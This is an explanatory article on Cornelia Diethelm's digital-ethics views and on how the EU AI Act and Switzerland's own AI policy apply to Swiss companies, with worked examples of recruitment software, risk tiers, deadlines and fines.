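# Cornelia Diethelm on the EU AI Act and Swiss companies

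## Who is Cornelia Diethelm, and what has Diethelm said about AI rules?

Cornelia Diethelm is a Swiss specialist in digital ethics, the study of which uses of data and technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) people should accept or refuse. She studied politics, business administration and economics at the University of Bern and later earned master's degrees in corporate communications and digital business. In early 2018 she founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility (CDR). In *Machine* (2019), a video interview with Diethelm, the Swiss bank Vontobel presented the CDR as Switzerland's first think tank for digital ethics.

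The CDR is also a business. Diethelm told Surber (2020), in *Digital Ethics*, that the think tank offers companies and other organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland a monthly trend report, an annual conference called Shift, talks, expert opinions and consulting. She also owns and manages Shifting Society AG, according to *Cornelia Diethelm*, her speaker page at HR Festival, a Swiss event for personnel managers. Both names remain in use. Ethos (2024), a Swiss organisation for responsible investment, described Shifting Society as her think tank, while Netzwoche's *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* (2026) still introduced her as founder of the CDR.

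Diethelm teaches at the HWZ, a business school in Zurich. By 2022 she was running its certificate course in digital ethics, which consists of 18 days of Friday and Saturday classes for people who work full-time. According to HWZ's *CAS Digital Ethics* (2022), the school designed the course for decision-makers, project leaders and staff units. Participants learn to spot ethical problems in the use of AI and to put solutions into practice in their own company.

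Much of the demand for Diethelm's views comes from business. Swiss Post published an article by her in 2019. Ethos invited her onto its podcast in April 2024 to discuss whether Swiss companies use digital tools responsibly, and the magazine HR Today hosted her on a live podcast in March 2026 about how AI becomes a risk. Diethelm told Surber that a company's awareness of ethics depends on the individuals there and is unrelated to its size, and that board members' interest had pleasantly surprised her.

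The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses, and it also covers organisations outside the EU that supply AI there or whose systems produce output for use there.

### Which possibilities to use, and which to forgo

The fullest account of how Diethelm thinks about rules is *Digitale Ethik*, a white paper she wrote with Peter Sennhauser, which the HWZ published in 2019. Diethelm and Sennhauser (2019) start from the premise that digital technology opens up so many possibilities that a society has to choose among them. It will want to use some, and it should deliberately forgo others because they conflict with values it already holds. They add that a society may also change its values, which makes their position less conservative than the word "forgo" suggests.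 Most of the paper consists of cases in which the choice is hard.

One of those cases begins with recruitment. According to Diethelm and Sennhauser, Amazon fed data on its several hundred thousand employees into software meant to rate job applicants automatically. Women were a minority in the data, the software treated female attributes as a disadvantage, and Amazon had to stop using it. Better data might fix such an error, but Diethelm and Sennhauser also ask what follows if the program is right. If data show that women drive more safely than men, an insurer could charge men more, and the price would reflect a real difference in risk. It would also weaken the solidarity on which insurance depends, since people pool their money because nobody knows who will suffer a misfortune. They extend the idea to health insurance, with surcharges for bad diets and discounts for good habits, until each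 person carries an individual risk and the insurer has no purpose left.

They note that the European Court of Justice has prohibited different liability premiums for men and women. They attribute the ban to solidarity, but the court's 2011 judgment rested on equal treatment of the sexes. Even so, the example separates two complaints that people often confuse. Amazon's software was unfair because it judged applicants badly, while the insurer's software could judge drivers well and still do something a society might not want.

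Public authorities face the same choice. Since 2017, an algorithm in the Swedish town of Trelleborg has decided who receives social assistance by comparing what applicants declare with other records, such as the tax register. The authorities considered it a complete success because they cut the staff from eleven to three and the number of recipients fell markedly. But Diethelm and Sennhauser also cite AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, which found that residents did not know a machine was deciding. The figures they give don't show whether the fall in recipients came from catching unjustified claims or from turning away people in need.

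Two passages bear on whether obeying the law is enough. The authors write that companies tell customers about data transfers, as the law requires, but that privacy notices fail in everyday life because people click them away. They also describe how PostFinance, a Swiss bank, and Swisscom, the country's largest telephone company, recorded everyone who rang customer service and computed a voiceprint from the recording. Customers could object, but only eight per cent did. The authors read this as a lack of alarm about voice analysis, but it illustrates their point about notices at least as well, since customers who never took in the information had little reason to object. The paper is not quite consistent on notices, because it ends by advising private individuals to read them attentively after explaining that people lack the time and interest to do so.

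On the role of the state they are brief. The market alone cannot deal with every new problem, so politics has to answer some of these questions. Any regulation, however, needs care, so that it does not choke off innovations that would improve people's lives. They then propose five measures for politicians and officials:

- a federal commission on digital ethics, to advise the government and to watch developments "insbesondere in der EU" (especially in the EU);
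- ethical principles for federal, cantonal and local authorities in sensitive fields such as security, health and education;
- more powers and resources for the data protection commissioners;
- training for politicians;
- public money for independent civil-society organisations.

The list does not include a general law on AI. That was a fairly common position in 2019, and it gives little reason to think Diethelm opposed such a law.

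### Direct statements on regulation

No statement by Diethelm on the AI Act itself is easy to find, either about its risk-based design or about whether Switzerland should follow it. Her known remarks on regulation in general come from 2019 and 2020, before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

The first is the article for Swiss Post, published on 26 June 2019, ahead of Diethelm's talk at the Connecta conference in Bern. In *Digital responsibility*, Diethelm (2019) puts compliance with data protection first, as a minimum, and then lists questions that remain once a company has complied. One is whether it is wise to analyse an applicant's voice or face during recruitment. Another is whether a customer should pay more for a book than a neighbour because a system rates that customer as better off. Her answer to cases like Amazon's is for companies to set their own guidelines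 and quality criteria.

The second is the interview with Surber in January 2020, in which Diethelm warned of "ethics washing", meaning ethical commitments that a company makes for show. She said ethics washing destroys trust and added, "It is only natural for that to lead to regulations." Here she predicted how governments would react, without endorsing any particular law. She also said that voluntary commitments take effect much faster against unethical business practices and are much more efficient in many areas. To make them credible, she wanted trained employees, ethics guidelines backed by swift governance, and a culture in which staff can raise sensitive subjects. She favoured outside ethics boards as well, because their members are not caught up in the company's logic.

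These statements show that Diethelm favours self-regulation first and considers laws likely if companies only pretend to regulate themselves. What this implies for her view of the AI Act is a matter of inference. In the white paper, Diethelm and Sennhauser write that a simple assessment of risks and consequences is not enough for ethical questions, and that effects and side effects must always be related to a society's values. This could be read as a criticism of the Act, which is built around risk, but its drafters also considered values, since danger to fundamental rights is one of the things that makes a use high-risk. They also want society to weigh benefits and harms separately for every field of application, which fits both the Act's sorting of AI by use and the Swiss preference for changing the law sector by sector. Diethelm told Netzwoche in October 2026 that her sense of what is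 urgent had changed in the past two years, so it would be unsafe to present a view from 2020 as her current opinion of a law that did not yet exist then.

### The Swiss course

Switzerland has no general AI law, but the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) concluded in a legal analysis for the government that existing Swiss law applies in full to AI. Laws against discrimination by employers, for example, also apply when an employer discriminates using software. The office also concluded that Switzerland would have to amend its law if it ratified the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and Switzerland is a member.

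The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, received that analysis as part of a wider review by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), dated 12 February 2025. One option was to ratify the Convention and implement it along the lines of the AI Act. Swiss companies would then have faced the same conditions for AI products as their EU competitors. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), that could have eased access to the EU's single market but would also have meant dense regulation in Switzerland.

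The Federal Council instead decided to ratify the Convention and to make the necessary changes mainly in the laws of individual sectors. The law firm Homburger concluded in *Swiss AI Regulation* that there will be no Swiss equivalent of the AI Act. The government also wanted non-binding measures, with a plan due by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commits the departments involved to take particular account of whether the Swiss approach is compatible with those of the country's main trading partners. That is a concession to the EU, since the Act can apply to Swiss exporters even if they are based only in Switzerland. Vasella, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a Swiss company may come under the Act by selling an AI system in the EU, or just by generating output that somebody uses there.

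In late October 2026 the government published an interim report. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), rules for the whole economy are to be limited to areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Everything else should go into sector law as far as possible. Officials asked all federal bodies about current and planned measures in their fields and compiled the answers. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) adds that this survey should also show where authorities already use AI and where the risks lie.

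The Federal Office of Communications also released a guide to drawing up an AI code at the same time. It describes the guide as a toolbox that trade associations and companies can use to build voluntary measures. The non-binding part of the plan also includes industry dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and self-commitments.

The toolbox is close to what Diethelm recommended in 2020, though nothing indicates that she helped create it. Her warning about ethics washing also applies to it, because a company can sign a voluntary code and change nothing without facing a legal penalty. If she was right, such codes would hasten the binding rules that many of their signatories hope to avoid.

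The Federal Office of Justice is due to open a consultation on those binding rules in spring 2027. Cantons, parties and associations will then comment on a draft before the government sends a bill to parliament. For now, a Swiss company's domestic duties come from existing law and any code it chooses to adopt.

### Business and its critics

economiesuisse, the umbrella federation of Swiss business, supports this course. In economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) the federation argues that if Switzerland does not allow companies to exploit AI's potential, other countries will, and Switzerland will lose innovative strength and appeal as a location. It therefore warns against hasty or excessive regulation. It has a more specific objection to the EU's model, too: economiesuisse holds that one law across all industries fails to do justice to the differences between them. When the Federal Council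 announced its decision in February 2025, the federation welcomed it in economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* and called for rules that rest on principles and will last as the technology changes.

The argument about differences between industries is the better of the two. A medical device and a credit check can go wrong in different ways, and each already has its own laws. The argument works less well for hiring software, which a hospital, a bank and a builder may all buy from the same supplier. The government seems to acknowledge this by planning general rules on non-discrimination and transparency. On the fear of losing ground to other countries, a lighter Swiss law helps a company most when its AI stays in Switzerland. Exporters to the EU save less, because the stricter rules apply to their EU business anyway.

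Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of the organisation that examined Trelleborg, argues for stronger rules. In *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, Müller (2022) analysed the draft Act and its effects on Switzerland, opening with systems that already check people's credit, forecast an unemployed person's chances of finding work, rate job applications and predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The people assessed usually have little say in whether such a system is used. In a later interview with Heimann for the news site Watson, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Müller rejected the idea that AI is an unstoppable force of nature and blamed intensive lobbying for Switzerland's slowness to regulate. Lobbying may explain the delay, but it does not answer economiesuisse's point about industries. Müller's case is stronger when it turns to the people these systems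 judge, because a voluntary code protects them only if the organisation judging them has adopted one.

Parliament has begun to prepare for the dispute. In October 2026, thirty members from both chambers founded a group on AI led by Dominik Blunschy, ahead of the consultation and an AI summit in Geneva, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

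## Which Swiss companies does the AI Act reach, and what must they do?

The AI Act may cover one Swiss company and not its neighbour, even if both use the same software. Coverage and duties depend on the kind of software, the company's role, where the system or its results end up, and how dangerous the use is. Recruitment, which Diethelm and Sennhauser discussed in 2019, is a good example. *Discrimination, Black Box, False Promises*, HR Festival's announcement of Diethelm's HR Today podcast, lists discrimination and black-box decisions, whose reasons nobody can see, among the dangers of AI in hiring. Suppose a Zurich firm has developed software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants.

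### Is it an AI system, and who is responsible for it?

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with all changes up to July 2026 marked. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Swiss law firm Vischer points out in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that most of this definition fits an ordinary spreadsheet. In Vischer's view, autonomy separates AI from other software, and a system is AI if its output depends at least partly on training and not only on rules that people wrote.

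On that reading, software that ranks applicants is an AI system if it learned from past hiring decisions, but not if it follows fixed rules, such as five points for a degree and three for fluent French, even if both programs put the same people in the same order. Vischer sees this as a possible way around the Act, because a program with fixed rules can do equally problematic things. It also admits that the line is blurred, since simple statistical forecasts work much like some machine learning. The definition also covers things few managers would think of as AI, such as text recognition in a photocopier.

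A company must next determine its role for each AI system separately. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service there under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. A company can be both. Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems.

Ethos made a similar distinction when it introduced its April 2024 podcast with Diethelm. It described one layer of responsibility for all companies that use digital tools, which means every large company and almost every small one, and another for companies that design and produce them. The wording is Ethos's, and there is no evidence that the distinction came from Diethelm.

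Ethos also differs from the Act in assigning the extra responsibility only to companies that make something. Under Article 25, an ordinary company can become a provider without making anything, if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or uses a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Vischer gives the example of using ChatGPT in the EU to analyse applicants' CVs. The original provider normally has to give the new one documents and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this restriction takes on a provider's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

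### When does the Act apply outside the EU?

Article 2 sets out whom the Act covers. Three of its rules matter most to Swiss companies:

- It covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever they are based.
- It covers deployers that are established or located in the EU, such as a Swiss group's German subsidiary.
- It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system "is used in the Union".

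Vischer presumes that a company counts as a provider only if it aimed its activities at the EU. On this reading, a Zurich firm would not become a provider merely because people in Germany can open its website.

Lawyers disagree about when output counts as used in the Union. According to Vischer, some legal writers hold that the Act regulates every AI system that affects people in the EU. Vischer rejects this, arguing that the Act lists affected people in the EU among those it covers only so that they can assert the few rights it gives them. If any effect on a person in the EU were enough, the separate conditions for providers and deployers would be pointless.

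That is a good argument against the widest reading, but it doesn't settle what "used" means. Vischer itself explains that the clause was meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by operating a system abroad that has effects in the EU. A court that gave weight to this purpose could find that a Zurich company "uses" a ranking in the Union when it acts on it there.

Vischer also finds the clause contradictory for providers. By definition, a provider has put a system on the EU market or into service there. A firm that supplies its software only in Switzerland is therefore not a provider, even if a client sends the results to Germany. Vischer considers this an oversight by the legislators, whose intention was clear, and leaves open how the authorities will handle it.

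### Four levels of risk

The top category consists of uses that the Act bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. In 2019, Diethelm asked about analysing an applicant's voice or face. The Act bans employers in the EU from doing this to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers applicants because the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace.

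High-risk uses are legal but come with the most duties. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example. A provider can sometimes exempt a system on the high-risk list by showing that it poses no significant risk, but must document its assessment. Systems that profile people, such as software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics, cannot be exempted. Vischer cites an estimate that only five to ten per cent of AI systems are high-risk, and expects a lower share in most companies. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

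Below these are systems that carry transparency duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, gives chatbots as an example, because people may take them for humans. If the Zurich firm adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, it must make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

For everything else, such as the photocopier, the Act sets no system-specific duties. The company must still support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI competently and recognise its risks.

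The AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. A Zurich firm that builds its ranking software on another company's model is normally the provider of the software only.

### One program, four companies

Suppose first that the Zurich firm sells its software to an employer in Germany. It places a high-risk system on the EU market, so the Act applies to it as a provider, just as it would to a firm in Berlin. From 2 December 2027 it will have to:

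- manage the system's risks and check the training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- build in automatic logs and the means for human oversight;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose;
- run a quality-management system and monitor the software after the sale.

Before the sale, the firm assesses the software against these requirements, which for recruitment systems it can do without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Because the firm is based outside the EU, Article 22 also requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it offers the system on the EU market. The representative keeps the documents ready for the authorities and deals with the authorities on the firm's behalf. A German subsidiary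 could be the representative. The German employer using the software is a deployer.

In the second case, a Swiss employer uses the software to fill a post in Munich. If managers in Munich work with the ranking, they are using the output in the Union, so the Act applies to the employer as a deployer. If only the personnel department in Zurich sees the ranking, whether the Act applies depends on how the disputed word "used" is interpreted. The employer would be unwise to count on an exemption, since it uses the ranking to decide who gets a job in Germany.

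A deployer's duties are lighter. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, and make sure the data it enters suit the system's purpose. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the system. An applicant rejected on the basis of the ranking can ask the employer to explain the system's part in the decision. A deployer does not need an authorised representative. A private employer also does not need to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, since that duty applies mainly to public bodies and to companies that assess people's credit or price life and health insurance.

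The third employer uses the software only for posts in Switzerland. Because it is based there and uses the output there, it is subject to Swiss law but not to the Act. The one complication is applicants who live across the border. A hospital in Basel may well rank people from Germany and France, and on the widest reading, that would be enough for the Act to apply. Vischer's narrower reading is more convincing, because the job, the employer and the use of the ranking are all in Switzerland.

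Finally, a Swiss customer of the Zurich firm puts its own brand on the software and sells it in Austria. The customer becomes the provider, with all the duties of the first case, and needs an authorised representative in the EU. The two firms can divide the work by contract. If the buyer in Austria is a dealer who puts the software on the market there, the dealer is an importer and has to check that the provider has met its duties.

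The Zurich firm is no longer the provider of the rebranded system, but it still has obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, specifies what the original provider must give the new one: sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also added a fine for breaches. The Zurich firm could hardly avoid these obligations by forbidding high-risk uses, since the purpose of its software is to rank applicants.

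### What applies in December 2026

Much of the confusion about dates arose because the EU changed the timetable six days before a major deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Its AI part, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, came into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May, but the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

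| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, and the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
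| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Swiss media reported the transparency duties correctly. The business magazine Bilanz announced them for 2 August 2026 in *Millionenbusse möglich* (2026). In September, the Zurich lawyer Alesch Staehelin wrote in his finews.ch column *KI im Einsatz, Haftung ungeklärt* (2026) that duties in force since that day also affect companies based in Switzerland. The Omnibus delayed only the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form, and only for systems already on the market. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay did not extend to chatbots or deepfakes.

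That delay ended on 2 December, so all the transparency duties now apply. Providers must make chatbots recognisable as AI and mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and, where emotion recognition is legal, tell people when they use it on them. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice covers marking, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

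The ninth prohibition, also in force since 2 December, covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A Swiss provider breaks it by offering an app built for that purpose, or a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older Swiss guides, such as Vasella's *FAQ on the AI Act* (2024), still give that date. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards were not ready. If a provider builds a system to these standards, the authorities presume that it complies with the Act. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

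The new date also gives companies a reason to sell early. If the Zurich firm lawfully puts its software on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. How useful the exemption is will depend on what counts as a significant change, because few companies sell the same software for years without altering it.

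Swiss machine builders have a separate timetable. The European Union moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules into machinery safety law. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act's.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 remains, but in a weaker form. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission's proposal would have replaced this with a task for governments, which is probably why some reports describe the duty as abolished. Under the final text, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must consider people's existing knowledge, the context of use and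 the people on whom they will use the system. A company that offers no training or guidance would still struggle to show that it complies.

The Zurich firm's ranking software is therefore not yet subject to the high-risk rules. The firm must already keep emotion recognition out of the product it sells in the EU, support its staff's AI literacy and identify any chatbot as a machine. It does not need an authorised representative until December 2027.

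### What a breach can cost

Article 99 caps fines, and national authorities decide the amount in each case. The cap for prohibited practices is €35 million or seven per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reprints the Act's rules on penalties. The cap is €15 million or three per cent for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency, and €7.5 million or one per cent for giving the authorities incorrect information.

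For small and medium-sized companies the rule is reversed, and the lower of the two figures applies. Take a firm with 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Limit for this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% = €1.4 million | €1.4 million |
| High-risk or transparency duty | €15 million | 3% = €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Incorrect information | €7.5 million | 1% = €200,000 | €200,000 |

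The EU defines small and medium-sized companies by size and does not require them to have a seat in the EU, so a Swiss firm should benefit too. The firm must have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Parent companies and other linked companies count towards these figures. If the firm with €20 million belonged to a large group, it would lose the lower limit, and a breach of a high-risk duty could cost €15 million or more.

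The Omnibus extended part of this relief to slightly larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for breaching a duty that applies to high-risk AI systems, down from €15 million. The relief does not cover prohibited practices, for which the same company could still be fined up to €35 million.

Article 99 sets no specific penalty limit for breaches of the AI literacy duty. The penalties depend mainly on each member state's rules, so a Swiss company that operates in several EU countries may face different consequences for the same lack of training.

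## What does Diethelm advise companies to do, and is it enough for the AI Act?

The EU weakened the AI literacy duty in 2026. In the interview of 14 October that year, Diethelm told Netzwoche, a Swiss IT magazine, that strengthening AI skills and critical thinking is more important than ever, among managers as well as staff. She came to this view through contact with people from different industries and walks of life. She said that people who don't know roughly how AI works either trust its results too much or use it where it doesn't belong.

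She also said that before ChatGPT, public debate was mainly about discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. Now people ask how jobs will change, how to avoid handing over their judgement to a machine, and how to ensure that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are safe. Diethelm still raises the older topics. The title of her March podcast at HR Festival put discrimination first and also mentioned "false promises", though the programme does not explain whose.

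### Start with the problem

For Diethelm, responsibility begins when a company decides which problem an AI system should solve. She thinks people often underestimate the effects of that decision. She said AI cannot make up for a lack of resources in schools and hospitals or remove the need for social contact. On this view, a care home with too few nurses makes a mistake when it decides to buy its residents a talking companion, whatever later tests of the product show.

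She also wants companies to build knowledge internally and have an ethical guideline for AI. People remain responsible for the results and for any harm. A company should also look at each new use of AI as a whole. In her experience, companies often don't take the time to do this.

This is sensible advice, and a firm with ten employees could follow most of it. It leaves open who should do the checking and what happens if that person objects. Diethelm wrote about this in a 2020 chapter on ethics boards.

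### What an ethics board does

The chapter appeared in *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung's collection of 48 essays on corporate responsibility in the digital age. Diethelm compared the boards of the insurer Mobiliar, Swisscom, the software group SAP, the IT consultancy Avanade and the drug maker Novartis.

The idea for an ethics board usually came from staff in compliance, data protection, data management or innovation, often because of a conflict. The marketing department wanted to know as much as possible about customers, the data protection officer worried about the company's reputation, and the communications department wanted the company to look responsible, partly because new regulation was looming. An ethics board weighs such interests against each other. Diethelm says its members come from different disciplines, have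 access to top management and assess a technology's consequences. The companies deliberately included several members who deal directly with customers. Mobiliar's board had 13 members, among them specialists in data analysis, data protection and cybersecurity.

Swisscom had a particularly strict procedure. In 2019 the company adopted six values, including transparency and customers' control over their own data. If a project raised ethical doubts, its team had to explain at a hearing how it had applied the values. The board then withdrew to vote. Nobody could abstain, and the company did not reveal how individual members had voted. The team heard the recommendation immediately, and if it refused to comply, top management decided. Diethelm found it remarkable that the burden of proof lay with the project team. Mobiliar's board, by contrast, advised teams and relied on persuasion, which she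 thought suited the insurer's decentralised culture.

Diethelm expected members of internal boards to take their cue from the highest-ranking person in the room and to avoid opinions that could damage their careers, a problem that no voting rule fully removes. She therefore recommended adding an external board where possible, and predicted that more companies would do so. But the external boards at SAP and Microsoft discussed the opportunities and dangers of AI without assessing individual projects. Novartis went further and asked a network of more than 30 outside specialists whether it was ethical to give a particular patient a drug that was still awaiting approval.

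The chapter's title calls ethics boards "ein starkes Signal nach innen und außen" (a strong signal inside and outside the company). Diethelm does not say when a board is only a signal, but her examples suggest that it is little more than that if it never sees real projects, or if a team can ignore its advice without having to justify itself. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, because most of the companies said little or nothing in public about their boards.

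There is little evidence that boards pay off. Avanade's Swiss branch says its public commitment to digital ethics motivated employees and won customers. Diethelm reports an estimate of five to ten per cent in extra Swiss revenue for 2018, but does not explain where the figure comes from. Avanade also turned down some questionable contracts, which may be more telling.

### How the advice compares with the Act

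The comparison that follows is not Diethelm's own. It is an inference from her advice and the text of the law.

Diethelm wants companies to train more people than the Act requires, explicitly including managers. Article 4 covers the people who operate and use a company's AI systems. That need not include a director who only decides what to buy, even though that director may be the one who puts AI where it doesn't belong. A company that followed her advice would probably also satisfy Article 4, as long as it adapted the training to its systems and the people it uses them on. For example, a general course on language models would do little for recruiters who work with ranking software.

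The Act is more specific than Diethelm about human responsibility. She says that people answer for the result. Under Article 26, a deployer must give whoever oversees a high-risk system real authority, monitor the system, and stop using it if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. A company that accepts responsibility for every outcome may still have nobody who is allowed to overrule the software. Diethelm's advice is closest to the Act on the danger of trusting AI too much. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Diethelm gives the same danger as a reason for training, and she doesn't limit her advice to high-risk systems.

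Diethelm's call to assess each new use resembles the Act's risk classification, but the two can lead to different results. Classification mostly means checking whether a use is on a list. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if the employer's careful assessment finds only advantages. A chatbot whose mistakes cost customers money normally stays in a lower category. Her timing makes legal sense, though, because a new use can turn a deployer into a provider.

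Her other recommendations have no direct equivalent in the Act. Apart from the prohibited practices, companies can decide for themselves whether AI is a sensible answer to their problem. The Act does not require them to have an ethical guideline or an ethics board.

There are larger gaps on the other side. Diethelm's definition of responsible AI in the interview and her chapter on boards leave out most of the administrative work that the Act involves:

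| Task | Who has to do it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | In practice, every company the Act covers | No general duty, but a company cannot classify systems it doesn't know it has |
| Role for each system | Every company the Act covers | Duties depend on the role, which can change with the brand or purpose |
| Technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | Documents ready before the sale and available for ten years afterwards |
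| Logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic recording, and storage for at least six months |
| Supplier contracts | Providers that build other firms' components into high-risk systems | A written agreement on information and technical access |

Contracts also matter to deployers, although the Act does not prescribe them in the same way. A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control. If recruitment software runs on the supplier's servers, an employer using it may have no logs when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, unless its contract gives it access.

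Diethelm is telling managers how to act responsibly, not writing a compliance manual, so these omissions don't make her advice wrong. But a manager who used it as a checklist for the Act would miss most of the required paperwork.

### Two failures

Diethelm told Netzwoche what can happen when companies skip a proper assessment. Customers get wrong answers, or the recruitment process screens out well-qualified people.

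Suppose a Swiss retailer's chatbot gives customers in Austria the wrong deadline for returning goods. Diethelm's advice could prevent this. A team that took the time to assess the chatbot would test it on real questions, and staff who understood language models would expect some answers to sound confident but be wrong. The Act would help much less. It requires the chatbot to tell customers that it is a machine, but its accuracy requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and this is not one.

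A legal check would catch an error that even thorough testing of a chatbot's answers would not reveal. Swisscom's *AI regulation and Governance*, a white paper for business customers, describes a medium-sized company that has an outside firm develop a chatbot and then launches it under its own name. Under the Act, the company is the provider, and the firm that did the programming has no role. Many managers would probably assume the reverse and leave the transparency duty to the developer.

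A company can disclose its use of AI and address possible mistakes in the same message. *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes a company that uses software to process some customer emails. When a customer asks to stop receiving advertising, the company replies that the system has recognised and recorded the request. Directly below, it admits that the system can be wrong and asks the customer to write back if it is. Employees had tried out the AI tools in workshops and helped to shape them, which is close to what Diethelm means by building knowledge internally.

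Rejected applicants are a harder case. An employer following Diethelm's advice might run the applications of its best current employees through the software to see whether it would have selected them. It might also have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. These tests can expose both discrimination and simpler errors, such as marking people down for an unusual career. Diethelm's example covers both, because she spoke of well-qualified people in general.

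From December 2027, the Act will add duties that apply however well the software ranks applicants. Employers whose software never overlooks a strong candidate will still break the law if they don't tell applicants about the system or don't keep the logs they control. The Act already bans employers from using software to infer applicants' emotions, for example from their voices, even if the software is accurate. An ethics board might well reject such analysis too, but it could also decide that the benefits justify it, and the law leaves almost no room for that judgement.

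Until the high-risk duties apply, the Act gives a qualified applicant little protection against a bad ranking. Existing law on discrimination and data protection still applies, but for the next year much of the applicant's protection depends on whether employers voluntarily carry out the kind of assessment Diethelm recommends.

### From guideline to procedure

A sceptic could say that recommending ethical guidelines makes matters worse, because companies that have them may feel they have done enough. Some evidence supports this. In the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume, three consultants from the auditing firm PwC cite survey figures from around 2020. More than 60 per cent of the companies surveyed had guidelines on digital ethics, but only just over a quarter considered the subject when setting their overall direction. PwC has an interest in finding such a gap because it sells advice on closing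 it. Still, the figures suggest that many guidelines had little influence on what companies did.

Diethelm recognises that a guideline alone isn't enough. Asked where ambition and reality are furthest apart, she told Netzwoche, "Schöne Dokumente sind schnell geschrieben" (fine documents are quickly written). She sees a guideline as one part of responsible AI, and assessing each use as the part that is neglected. The remedy she offers in that answer is to invest the time, which doesn't tell a company how to make sure the assessment happens.

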